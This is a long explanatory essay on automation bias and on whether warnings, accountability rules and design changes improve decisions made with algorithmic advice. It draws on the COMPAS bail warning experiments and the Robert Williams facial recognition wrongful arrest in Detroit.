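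The predictions came from a simple statistical model that the researchers had trained on Florida data to stand in for COMPAS, whose formula is secret. The model was correct for 68% of defendants, close to the rate for COMPAS, and participants saw that figure beside every prediction. It did better on the 50 cases in the study. It predicted that 18 people would reoffend, while police records showed that 24 had, and three-quarters of its errors were people who reoffended after it predicted they would not. These figures imply nine errors of that kind and three of the opposite error, so the model was correct in 38 of the 50 cases, or 76%.

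Seeing the prediction had only a small effect, which tended to move participants toward expecting no new crime. In the second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, but they became no more likely to follow the advice, even when the early advice was mostly correct. In the third study, paying participants to follow the advice made them more responsive to it, but paying them for correct answers did not.

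These participants deferred much less than Skitka's students in the flight simulator, perhaps because they answered only one question at a time and probably already had some opinions about crime. With every case, they also read that the program was wrong about roughly one defendant in three, which is itself a kind of warning.

A further warning can do little to reduce people's reliance on a prediction they already give little weight. If the jurors in the later experiment relied on predictions as little as these online workers did, a finding that the court's cautions had no effect would be weaker evidence about people who defer heavily, such as a caseworker with a long queue.

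### Testing the court's cautions

In the 2021 experiment, participants considered fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. In the standard version, they decided first without the machine's prediction and then again with it. The researchers recorded each participant's estimate of risk, confidence in that estimate and decision on bail. They also checked whether the warnings made participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

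They then varied the warning and the conditions around it. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a summary of the experiment, gives these outcomes:

| Version of the experiment | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's cautions | None found, though risk estimates and confidence changed |
| Cautions in plain language | Essentially the same as with the court's wording |
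| Added information about the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No first decision before the prediction | None found |
| More defendants from violent cases | Essentially the same, for predictions of general or violent crime |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially where it was closer to the truth |

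Plain language worked no better than the court's wording, so hard-to-read legal language does not explain that wording's poor results. The court's cautions also omit how often COMPAS is wrong, but telling people that the machine's accuracy was low made no real difference either.

In the version without a first decision, participants saw the prediction before deciding anything, and the warnings still did not change their decisions. Asking for a first decision could hide a real effect of the warning, because people like to be consistent and someone who has already chosen bail may stick with it whatever the prediction or the warning. Seeing the prediction first is also closer to what judges do, since they usually have the score in the file from the start, as Horne did.

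The result for feedback and payment was weakly significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as large between 5% and 10% of the time. With this many versions under test, one such result could easily be luck. The result with graphical warnings met the usual, stricter standard. But that version also included feedback and payment, so the experiment does not show what bold graphics would do by themselves in an ordinary case file.

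### Why estimates can change while decisions stay the same

Bail in this experiment was a yes-or-no decision, so a change in a participant's risk estimate could affect the decision only if it crossed their threshold for detention. Suppose a participant would detain anyone with more than a 50% chance of reoffending. If a warning lowers their estimate for one defendant from 70% to 62%, they have taken the warning seriously but would still detain the defendant. A change this small could alter the outcome only for defendants near the 50% threshold. A participant might also decide mainly on the seriousness of the charge, so the estimate would hardly matter.

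*Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, interprets the Wisconsin court's cautions as an attempt to instill skepticism about the tool's accuracy in general and its assessments of minority offenders in particular. The experiment suggests that a written warning can change how people regard a prediction without changing what they decide. An agency that surveyed its staff after introducing a warning might therefore find that they trusted the tool less and conclude that the warning had worked, even though applicants got the same decisions as before.

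The warnings could still have had an effect on bail decisions that was too small for the experiment to detect. But they would be worth having only if they also improved those decisions, and participants did not get better at identifying who reoffended.

### Why stronger warnings can make decisions worse

The strongest version did change decisions, and arithmetic partly explains why it could do harm. Advice can change an answer only when it differs from what the person already thinks, and on a yes-or-no question exactly one of the two is then right. Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right and *h* the share the person gets right alone. The share of cases in which only the tool is right, minus the share in which only the person is right, is *a* − *h*. So when the tool is more accurate than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements.

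If a tool is right in 68 of 100 cases, a person is right in 60, and they disagree in 30, then the tool is right in 19 of the disagreements and the person in 11. (All the figures except the 68 are invented.) A person who accepts the tool's answer in a third of the disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, gets about 63 cases right. If a warning halves how often they accept it, the total drops to about 61, because most of the additional answers they keep are wrong.

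The loss is small because this person already gave the tool little weight. Someone who deferred to the tool whenever they disagreed with it would have 68 correct answers, and a warning that halved how often they deferred would reduce that number by about four.

Participants in the experiment turned away more from advice that was closer to the truth, which is worse than this even-handed skepticism. The reason is less clear. People may find advice least convincing when it departs from their own view, and those departures may be where a machine has most to add. Another experiment using COMPAS data, described in the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Report 2020–2023*, gives this explanation some support. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and colleagues found that people prefer advice from algorithms whose errors resemble typical human errors over advice from algorithms that complement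 human knowledge. A person with that preference who hears that machines are unreliable might keep the advice that repeats their own mistakes and drop the advice that would have corrected them.

### How far the results apply to judges

People with jury experience know more about courts than most, but juries decide guilt and do not set bail. In their 2019 study, the researchers defended testing laypeople because judges differ in too many ways, including whether they already use such tools and how their local courts view detention. This is a fair concern when a study has only a few judges, but with enough of them, assigning the warning at random would even out those differences. The stronger argument for laypeople is probably that it is hard to find 878 judges.

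Judges might also be more likely than novices to discount good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which experts tend to discount good advice and novices tend to accept bad advice. In one of these studies, by Jussupow and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. If judges are like those radiologists, general skepticism would make the problem worse. But a judge who has used COMPAS for years and was trained to rely on it may defer to it more than a juror who is new to it, and an experiment with newcomers cannot test that.

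The cautions changed estimates of risk but not bail decisions. They might still affect the length of sentences, because a sentence can vary by months and a slightly lower estimate could shorten it slightly. The choice between prison and probation, which was disputed in Loomis's case, is more like bail, since a small change in the estimate matters only if it crosses a threshold.

Participants' decisions didn't send anyone to jail, and no participant had to answer for a crime committed by someone they had released. Feedback and payment were meant to make accuracy matter more, but they also made the experiment less like a courtroom. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledged, about their own earlier design, that real judges don't get feedback on every case, never get it immediately, and don't normally gain or lose money by their decisions. The only version of the warnings that clearly changed decisions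 therefore depended on conditions that judges don't have.

It is also hard to tell from any such dataset whether the advice was right, because a court that detains someone cannot learn what that person would have done on bail. The 2019 study used crimes committed in the two years after release as a stand-in, which its researchers called imperfect. Some advice may have been counted as wrong when it was reasonable, or as right when it was not.

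The effect of a warning depends on which way the tool tends to err. The model in the 2019 study mostly erred by clearing people who later reoffended. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, in a Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods report, found that COMPAS leans the other way, giving much more weight to not releasing people who will reoffend than to not detaining people who won't. If a warning reduces a tool's influence, more people are released when the tool errs toward detention, and more are detained when it errs toward release. People who support a warning to protect defendants are therefore assuming that the tool errs toward detention.

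*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzes a randomized trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, which compared judges' decisions with and without another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. When the tool's recommendations differed from the judges' decisions, the recommendations tended to be harsher. The trial did not test a warning, but a court could test one the same way, by attaching the cautions to a random half of its files and comparing the decisions.

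### Notices that people see every day

An experiment that lasts one session provides little evidence about how people respond to a warning the hundredth time they see it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, raised a similar concern about the Wisconsin cautions in *Requirement 3*. It called disclosure an important first step but warned that judges could become inured to long text repeated at the start of every report. It also objected that the cautions do not make clear how judges should interpret a score's practical limits.

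Chatbots repeat warnings far more often. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers that makes comparisons with finance and medicine, notes that the same standard wording often accompanies many kinds of answers. A user might see the same notice under a correct conversion of miles to kilometers and under a wrong drug dose. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the user gradually learns to skip the notice. Placement, prominence and framing also affect how well a warning works.

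Experiments on disclaimers measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues that measured how far medical students took ChatGPT's advice in diagnostic reasoning, comparing those who saw the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" with those who did not. Another experiment on the list paired wrong AI answers to law-school admission questions with a disclaimer, with highlighting, or with advice that implied the answer without stating it. This second experiment is the better test of whether a disclaimer helps because it measured both overreliance and appropriate reliance.

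The closest everyday parallel is clinical software, which has long interrupted hospital staff with recommendations. Clinicians who see too many develop alert fatigue, meaning they stop giving each one proper attention. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work by Ancker and colleagues in which high volumes of recommendations substantially reduced how often clinicians accepted them. In a study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found weighing the AI's findings so burdensome that they stopped using them.

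False alarms may not fully explain this. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less advice over the course of the experiment, even though all the advice was appropriate. These participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so bad experiences with the tool cannot explain the decline. The researchers attribute it to the repeated effort of comparing a recommendation with one's own judgment.

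The effects of fatigue depend on whether people are tired of the tool's advice or of warnings about it. A doctor who is tired of alerts ignores the tool's advice, even when it is good, while a hearing officer who is tired of notices ignores the warning and may go on accepting the tool's advice as before. An agency that adds a paragraph to its notice after every new failure gives officers more to read and probably makes them read less of it.

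### Training and experience

Training could avoid some of this, because an official takes it once instead of repeating it with every file. In the experiment that Citron relied on, training reduced errors of commission but did not measurably reduce errors of omission. That is still a better result than the court's cautions had in the bail experiment, though flying a simulator and judging defendants are too different to compare directly.

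One difference may be that the Wisconsin cautions describe the tool's defects, while the training described a habit of the person using it. A person who knows about the habit can try to counter it, for example by looking at the evidence again before agreeing, but a judge who has read that COMPAS used a national sample has no equivalent step to take. Training would not prevent errors of omission, because a missing alert gives people nothing to stop and check.

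Experience is a poor substitute for training. Even the 2019 participants, who got far more feedback than a judge does, did not learn to follow advice that was usually right. One outcome teaches little, because whether a defendant reoffends depends on so much that is not in the file. A low-risk defendant who reoffends does not show that the score was wrong, since some people in an accurately scored low-risk group will reoffend.

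### Warnings tied to one answer

A more useful warning would tell the decision-maker which answers to doubt. Wolczynski and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which a language model expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure", and this reduced overreliance among people looking up information. The result may not carry over to judges, because a prediction about what a defendant will do in the next two years can't be looked up and is harder to verify than a fact.

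The invented tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases can show what such a statement adds. Suppose an official has time to examine only 20 files closely. A general warning gives the official no reason to choose one file over another, and 20 files picked at random will contain about four of the tool's errors. If the tool instead marks its 20 least certain answers, and eight of those are wrong, the official can find twice as many errors with the same amount of work.

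Still, 12 of the 20 marked answers are right, so an official who rejected them all would do worse than one who accepted them all. More generally, a tool that estimates its own uncertainty accurately never gives a yes-or-no answer it rates as more likely wrong than right, because it would give the opposite answer. A statement of uncertainty is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not by itself a reason to disagree. The statement helps only if the official has information or judgment that the tool lacks, and enough time to use it.

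A tool's statement of its uncertainty also has to be accurate. If the tool assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, the marks direct officials to the wrong files and make the unmarked mistakes look safe. A general warning at least doesn't make any particular answer look safe.

### Tools that sometimes withhold advice

Some designers go further and have the tool withhold some of its advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes an algorithm that takes account of the person it is advising and gives advice only when doing so is likely to improve that person's decision. When the tool gives no advice, the person has no bad recommendation to resist.

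Whether withholding advice helps depends on which cases are chosen. Suppose the invented tool withholds advice on the 20 cases where its answers have the lowest confidence scores. An official who accepted 95% of its advice would have got about 12 of them right. If the official can get 14 right alone, withholding advice adds about two correct decisions. But if the 20 cases are picked at random, the tool would have been right in 16 of them, and the same official would have got about 15 right with its advice. Getting 14 right alone would then mean about one fewer correct decision.

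A preregistered experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether an AI's silence in some cases also changes how people treat the advice they do get. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that advised on every decision, while the other had an AI that they knew would advise on only some. The researchers picked the silent cases at random and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so any difference had to come from people's reaction to the silence.

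The reaction depended on how expert people considered themselves. Those who rated their financial knowledge highly accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none than when it always gave some, and their acceptance declined less over time. They also reported less burden from comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgment, which appeared to account for the difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted more advice when it would improve their decisions, and so made more accurate decisions. Those who rated their knowledge low tended to accept less advice when the AI sometimes gave none.

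This is promising for judges and senior officials, who probably see themselves as experts and may well underuse good advice. But all the advice in the experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. A real tool will give some wrong advice, and people who have become more receptive may accept more of that too, which the experiment could not measure. The results also suggest that if a benefits office gave everyone the same selective tool, its veterans might become more willing to use good advice and its newest caseworkers less willing.

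## Printed warnings on police facial recognition results

Many US police reports on facial recognition searches carry a printed notice that a match is only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. This warning is shorter and firmer than the Wisconsin cautions and rules out one particular use of the advice. Detroit police received such a notice with the match that led them to arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him.

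### How a search picks a face

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March, a detective asked for a facial recognition search using stills from the store's security video, and Michigan State Police ran it. The stills were poor, showing the thief in a baseball cap with his face in shadow and at an angle to the camera. Michael King, a biometrics researcher, reconstructed the search for Williams's lawyers in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023).

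The software finds the face in the picture, known as the probe image, and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of the face. It then compares this template with that of every photo in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. The score is not the probability that two photos show the same person, and its scale varies between algorithms. Some systems show only candidates above a chosen score, but Michigan's appeared to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores.

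State police used two algorithms to search about 49 million images, including current and expired driver's license photos. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired license photo came ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. His current license photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. A separate FBI search produced no candidates.

An analyst then looked through the candidates and chose Williams. The analyst found several features consistent between the two pictures, but rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that eight features, including the hairline, ears and jawline, were hidden or obstructed. A supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

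A candidate near the top of such a list can easily be innocent, because the search ranks photos by resemblance and a huge database contains many people who look alike. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million photos of other people looks as much like the thief as his own license photo does. A database of 49 million would then contain about 49 such photos. If the thief has no photo in the database, every candidate is innocent, but a system that returns a fixed number of candidates will still rank one of them first.

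The result Detroit received showed none of this. In *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023), the city admitted that the report included no confidence score and no other candidates, and that police never asked for them. The detective saw one name and had no way to know that eight photos had ranked above it.

### The notice and the arrest

The report carried a prominent notice in capital letters. As the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes it, the match was "an investigative lead only", a phrase highlighted in red, and "not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, is enough evidence to make it reasonable to believe that the person committed a crime. The notice also called for further investigation to develop probable cause. The city admitted that the notice read this way.

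Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case, tried to show photos to people who had been in the store. Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and the employee he approached in June never took part. In July 2019 police instead showed six photos to the store's loss-prevention contractor. She picked Williams, though she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the security video.

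According to the complaint, Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant, writing that facial recognition had come back with "a hit" for Williams. He reported the contractor's identification but did not mention that she had not been in the store. A sergeant from a timekeeping unit, with no investigative experience, approved the request, as did the prosecutor's office and a magistrate. The city denied much of the complaint's account of the line-up and the request. If the account is right, the magistrate read about the hit and the identification but not the warning that came with the match.

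Police arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and nobody had checked where he was. When officers showed him a still from the video, he held it next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest.

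The detective could have believed he was following the notice. It called for further investigation, and a photo line-up is further investigation. The notice did not explain what kind of evidence would be enough.

Automation bias is also only one possible cause. The case was a months-old shoplifting with no cooperative eyewitness, and according to the complaint, the detective had received no training in detective work or facial recognition. Such a detective might have accepted a weak lead from any source. Williams's lawyer, Victoria Burton-Harris, gave more weight to the match itself, telling the public radio station KUOW that it "framed and informed" everything officers did afterward.

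### Why the line-up was not independent evidence

In a photo line-up, police show a witness one suspect among several people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks the suspect from memory, this can be good evidence, because a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler. In Williams's case, the contractor had the same video and a still from it in front of her, so she was repeating the computer's task. Whatever made the picture misleading to the software and the analyst could also mislead her, so her choice of Williams gave less independent support to the computer's match than it seemed to.

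She also knew about the match. Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist hired by Williams's lawyers, wrote in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) that Bussa had told the contractor how police had found their suspect. The complaint names a different detective, and the city denied that version. An officer later told her that the thief might not be among the photos, but by then she had heard that the software had found someone. Kovera cites an experiment in which students tried to identify a vandal from a line-up that did not include him. 78% picked somebody when the instructions suggested he was there, compared with 33% when they said he might not be.

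The task is difficult even without such hints. In another experiment that Kovera cites, people could look at a live person and ten photos at the same time. When the person was not in any of the photos, 37.8% still picked someone. The contractor took seven minutes to choose, but accurate witnesses usually recognize a face within seconds.

A properly instructed, real eyewitness would have avoided some of these problems but not all. A facial recognition search selects a suspect because he looks like the person in the video, while police choose the lineup's fillers in some other way, so the suspect will tend to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the result "a rigged lineup".

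Suppose, to use invented numbers, that police run line-ups on 100 leads, of whom five are guilty, and witnesses pick out three of the five. If the 95 innocent people look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, witnesses might pick out 5% of them, or about five people. Three of the eight identifications would then be right. If the innocent people are lookalikes and witnesses pick out 40% of them, there are 38 mistaken identifications, and only three of 41 are right. In both cases, the detective just sees a witness pick out the suspect.

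Detroit police also wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. In a brief in her case, the ACLU (2024) made the related argument that an identification based solely on a facial recognition result is inherently suggestive.

### The 2024 settlement

Williams sued in 2021. The agreement that ended the case is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Its first two clauses set out its purpose and state that the city does not admit liability, and its last three cover formalities. The others work as follows:

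- Clause 3 commits Detroit to a new facial recognition policy. Police may run searches only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead, and the lead report must accompany any warrant request.
- Clause 4 requires standard forms. Examiners must record the defects of the probe image, any changes they made to it, the date of the matched photo, and how many other photos of the same person are in the database.
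- Clause 5 commits Detroit to a new line-up policy. Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. An officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect must present the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.
- Clause 6 orders an audit, within 180 days, of cases since February 2017 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. If nothing independent supported the arrest or warrant, police must notify the prosecutor.
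- Clause 7 requires training, including on the technology's lower accuracy for people with darker skin.
- Clause 8 bars the police from weakening the new protections for four years.
- Clause 9 settles Williams's claim for money. The court filing redacts the amount, which White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported as $300,000.
- Clauses 10 and 11 let either side ask the federal court to enforce the agreement, also for four years.

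Detroit had made some of these changes already. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the department changed its line-up and facial recognition policies after Woodruff's arrest. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department also cited an earlier policy, written after it arrested Williams, with three independent sign-offs. The settlement made it harder for the department to reverse these changes.

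The new policy still requires lead reports to warn that a result is not a positive identification, that poor images make errors more likely, and that any match is false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. The forms also make the warning more specific to the case. A detective who reads that the database held a newer photo of Williams that the search had not returned has a reason to doubt that match.

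The larger change is that an arrest or warrant request "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence", and a match combined with a line-up identification does not qualify. Police may not hold a photo line-up until a supervisor confirms that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Before an arrest, the detective must mark on the form what other evidence supports it, such as DNA, fingerprints or phone records, and two senior officers must approve.

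The old notice left the detective to judge how much investigation was enough. Under the rule, one combination of evidence is never enough, and other people can stop the arrest. The rule is also stricter than the duty on Wisconsin judges, who can cite grounds that overlap with what is in the score. Under this policy, police could not have run a search for a shoplifter, shown the contractor a line-up or asked for a warrant on the evidence they had.

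The rule still depends on what the senior officers accept as independent. One box on the form is for witness statements, and a witness who has heard about the match could provide one. The match may prompt the detective to look for other evidence, but that evidence is independent only if it would not also point to an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A second person's opinion of the same video would point to the lookalike too, but phone records usually would not, because the lookalike was probably somewhere else.

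Supervisors can also approve requests without checking them carefully. In 2019 they approved both the match and the warrant request without catching the mistake. Under the new policy, senior officers at least have a form listing the other evidence, and officers can lose their jobs for misusing the technology.

### Arrests without other evidence elsewhere

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) showed that the problem went well beyond Detroit. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified through facial recognition without other evidence, despite local standards. In most cases police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis. Another summary, Best of AI's *Arrested by AI* (2025), puts the number of departments examined at 23 and adds that one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

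Most departments do not have to disclose when they use the technology, so reporters could examine only those whose records they could get, and these 23 were not a random sample. Departments with accessible records might be more careful than others, or they might use facial recognition more. The finding also counts departments rather than arrests. A department with one such arrest among hundreds counts the same as one that makes them every week, so 15 out of 23 does not mean that police break the rule in two-thirds of cases.

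It is still strong evidence that a written standard does not ensure that police follow it. Many of these departments already required independent evidence, as Detroit later agreed to do. Detroit's version adds an outside court, a paper trail and a ban on the shortcut of relying on a match plus a line-up. That shortcut seems to be common. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that police relied on problematic witness statements in six of the cases the Post investigated.

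Wrongful arrests continued after the Post's report. The ACLU of Georgia's list of more than a dozen cases includes those of Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota, and Beau Burgess, whom police in Orlando, Florida, arrested that August.

### The police case and the missing error rate

Police argue that facial recognition gives them leads in cases that would otherwise have none, and that the wrongful arrests come from bad detective work. James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, called the investigation "clearly sloppy". Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* takes a similar view. Other ways of finding suspects are unreliable too. Kovera reports that in studies of nearly 17,000 real eyewitnesses, almost 40% of those who identified someone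 picked a known-innocent filler.

The software can also be very accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests algorithms on databases of up to 12 million people. With good portrait photos, the best algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches, according to NIST findings quoted in King's *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (2023). That figure applies only when the right person is in the database, and it doesn't cover searches that start from a poor image, such as a dark still of a man in a cap. King argues that police need stricter limits on the images they search with, especially for minor crimes.

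This evidence doesn't show how often a match leads police to arrest the wrong person, because neither the number of wrongful arrests nor the total number of arrests that followed a match is known. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post had found eight wrongful arrests, which it thought were "probably a small sample of the problem". Some people never learn that software picked them out, because officers often describe their work in language that hides its use, according to Biometric Update. Others may plead guilty or have their charges dropped without anyone tracing the mistake. The true number of wrongful arrests could be many times higher than eight.

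Craig once estimated that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Even if he was right, that figure would apply to leads rather than arrests, because detectives drop many bad leads before arresting anyone. Biometric Update reported that six of the seven wrongful arrests known at the time involved Black people. NIST has found higher false-match rates for Black people with many algorithms, though the most accurate ones now show very small differences. But police may also run more searches for Black suspects, and seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

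Detroit's audit could help because it covers every arrest in more than six years that followed a lead, including those nobody complained about. But it measures whether police had independent evidence, not whether they arrested the right person.

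## Experiments on making people justify their decisions

Detroit detectives now have to write down what evidence besides a face match supports an arrest, and Citron wanted hearing officers to explain why they relied on a computer. Both requirements are based on the idea that people look harder at a case when they have to justify their decision. Experiments support this mainly for people who have not yet made up their minds and who expect questions from someone whose views they don't know. People who have already taken a position tend to use their reasons to defend it.

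A rule requiring reasons can also involve several things that experiments usually test separately. A hearing officer might have to write reasons, expect a supervisor to question the decision, or reach an answer before seeing the computer's. The computer might also explain its finding to the officer. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an officer might have to write reasons that nobody reads.

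### Answering for performance in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directives. Some students expected to answer for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable.

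In the NASA experiment by Skitka described earlier, nobody had to justify their decisions, and 23.1% of the students with an aid followed all six of its wrong directives. Students with an aid rated the work just as hard as students without one did, and said they had tried just as hard. If they were relying on the aid, they did not notice, so a reminder that someone will ask about accuracy might help just by drawing their attention to this reliance.

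Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may follow the aid's directive without checking anything else, or they may see the contrary information and give it too little weight. A duty to justify a decision seems more likely to help with the first problem, because someone who expects questions has a reason to look at the gauges. Someone who still trusts the computer after looking at them can give a sincere and detailed justification without changing the decision.

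*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found that accountability helped in another military-style task. In a simulated combat exercise, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. The sample is small for comparing two levels of reliability with and without accountability. It is also unclear from a count of all errors whether the accountable students got better at spotting bad advice or just ignored the aid more.

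In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. But when the researchers looked back through the results, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same link in work with students and commercial pilots.

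That link may not be causal, because careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Imposed accountability may have failed because pilots already answer to airlines and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's questions added little. Having to justify decisions could also add little for judges, who have long had to explain their sentences, but more for caseworkers whose decisions nobody normally reads.

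### Writing reasons before and after taking a position

The clearest evidence on timing comes from an experiment that did not involve computers. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know.

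Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and half did so afterward. Trained scorers then rated the complexity of these written thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, and 3 meant the writer recognized at least two. A 5 meant the writer recognized at least two sides and explained how they related, for example by saying when each consideration should take priority.

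| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity when they wrote first | Complexity when they took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to face someone with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they wrote before taking a position, and less complex if they wrote afterward. The researchers concluded that people who haven't yet taken a position criticize their own views to prepare for objections they can't predict, while people who have taken one look for reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong.

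Both groups knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, so advance notice does not explain the difference. Perhaps those who took a position first had thought carefully beforehand and then wrote only the case for their side. The experiment measured what people wrote, not whether their positions were sound. Either way, someone reading reasons written after taking a position would learn little about the writer's doubts. The same applies to a reviewer who receives a hearing officer's reasons after the decision.

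Even the best average score, 2.05, was well short of the score for recognizing two sides of an issue. Someone deciding whether to trust a computer's finding over a claimant's account needs at least to recognize both sides.

The participants who knew their audience also shifted their views toward that audience's if they wrote before taking a position. On a seven-point scale, where higher meant more liberal, the average was 5.49 when participants expected to face a liberal, 4.37 when they expected a conservative, and 4.80 when they were anonymous. Similarly, an official who knows that management bought a tool to speed up decisions and will read the official's reasons may find it easiest to agree with the tool.

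*Do the Right Thing* simulated an advertising meeting with staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and it could also push them toward information acceptable to the people they answered to.

Earlier experiments that Tetlock and colleagues summarize had more encouraging results. People who expected to justify their judgments paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it. They also became less overconfident in predicting other people's behavior. A risk score at the front of a file probably works somewhat like a first impression, so the finding about first impressions is perhaps the strongest psychological argument for telling officials early that someone will ask about their reasoning.

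But pressure can have the opposite effect on someone with a past decision to defend. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a skeptical board.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. They concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how people decided rather than whether the result was good. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

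Holding people accountable for how they decide, rather than for results, suits benefits offices and courts, where the results often become known late or never. If a bail judge is held accountable for results, one low-risk defendant who reoffends can make the judge look reckless, and the judge may respond by detaining more people. Accountability for the process instead requires the judge to show that he or she checked the criminal record behind the score and considered what the score left out.

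Citron's rule meets some of the conditions. Hearing officers would know about the duty before each case, and she wanted them to explain how they had used the computer's findings, which is a question about process. But people normally write a decision after making it. An agency could reorder the form so that the officer lists the evidence for and against the computer's finding before recording an outcome, though the officer could still decide privately first.

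Such a form should be tested before anyone assumes it works. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considered calls for more accountability among intelligence analysts after the failures over 9/11 and Iraq. It recommended controlled field trials to check that the good effects outweigh the bad.

### Making people think before they can accept advice

A designer can build a step into a task that makes people think before they can accept an answer, instead of relying on a later conversation. This is called cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

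Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. The researchers made it give wrong advice a quarter of the time by having it overlook the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

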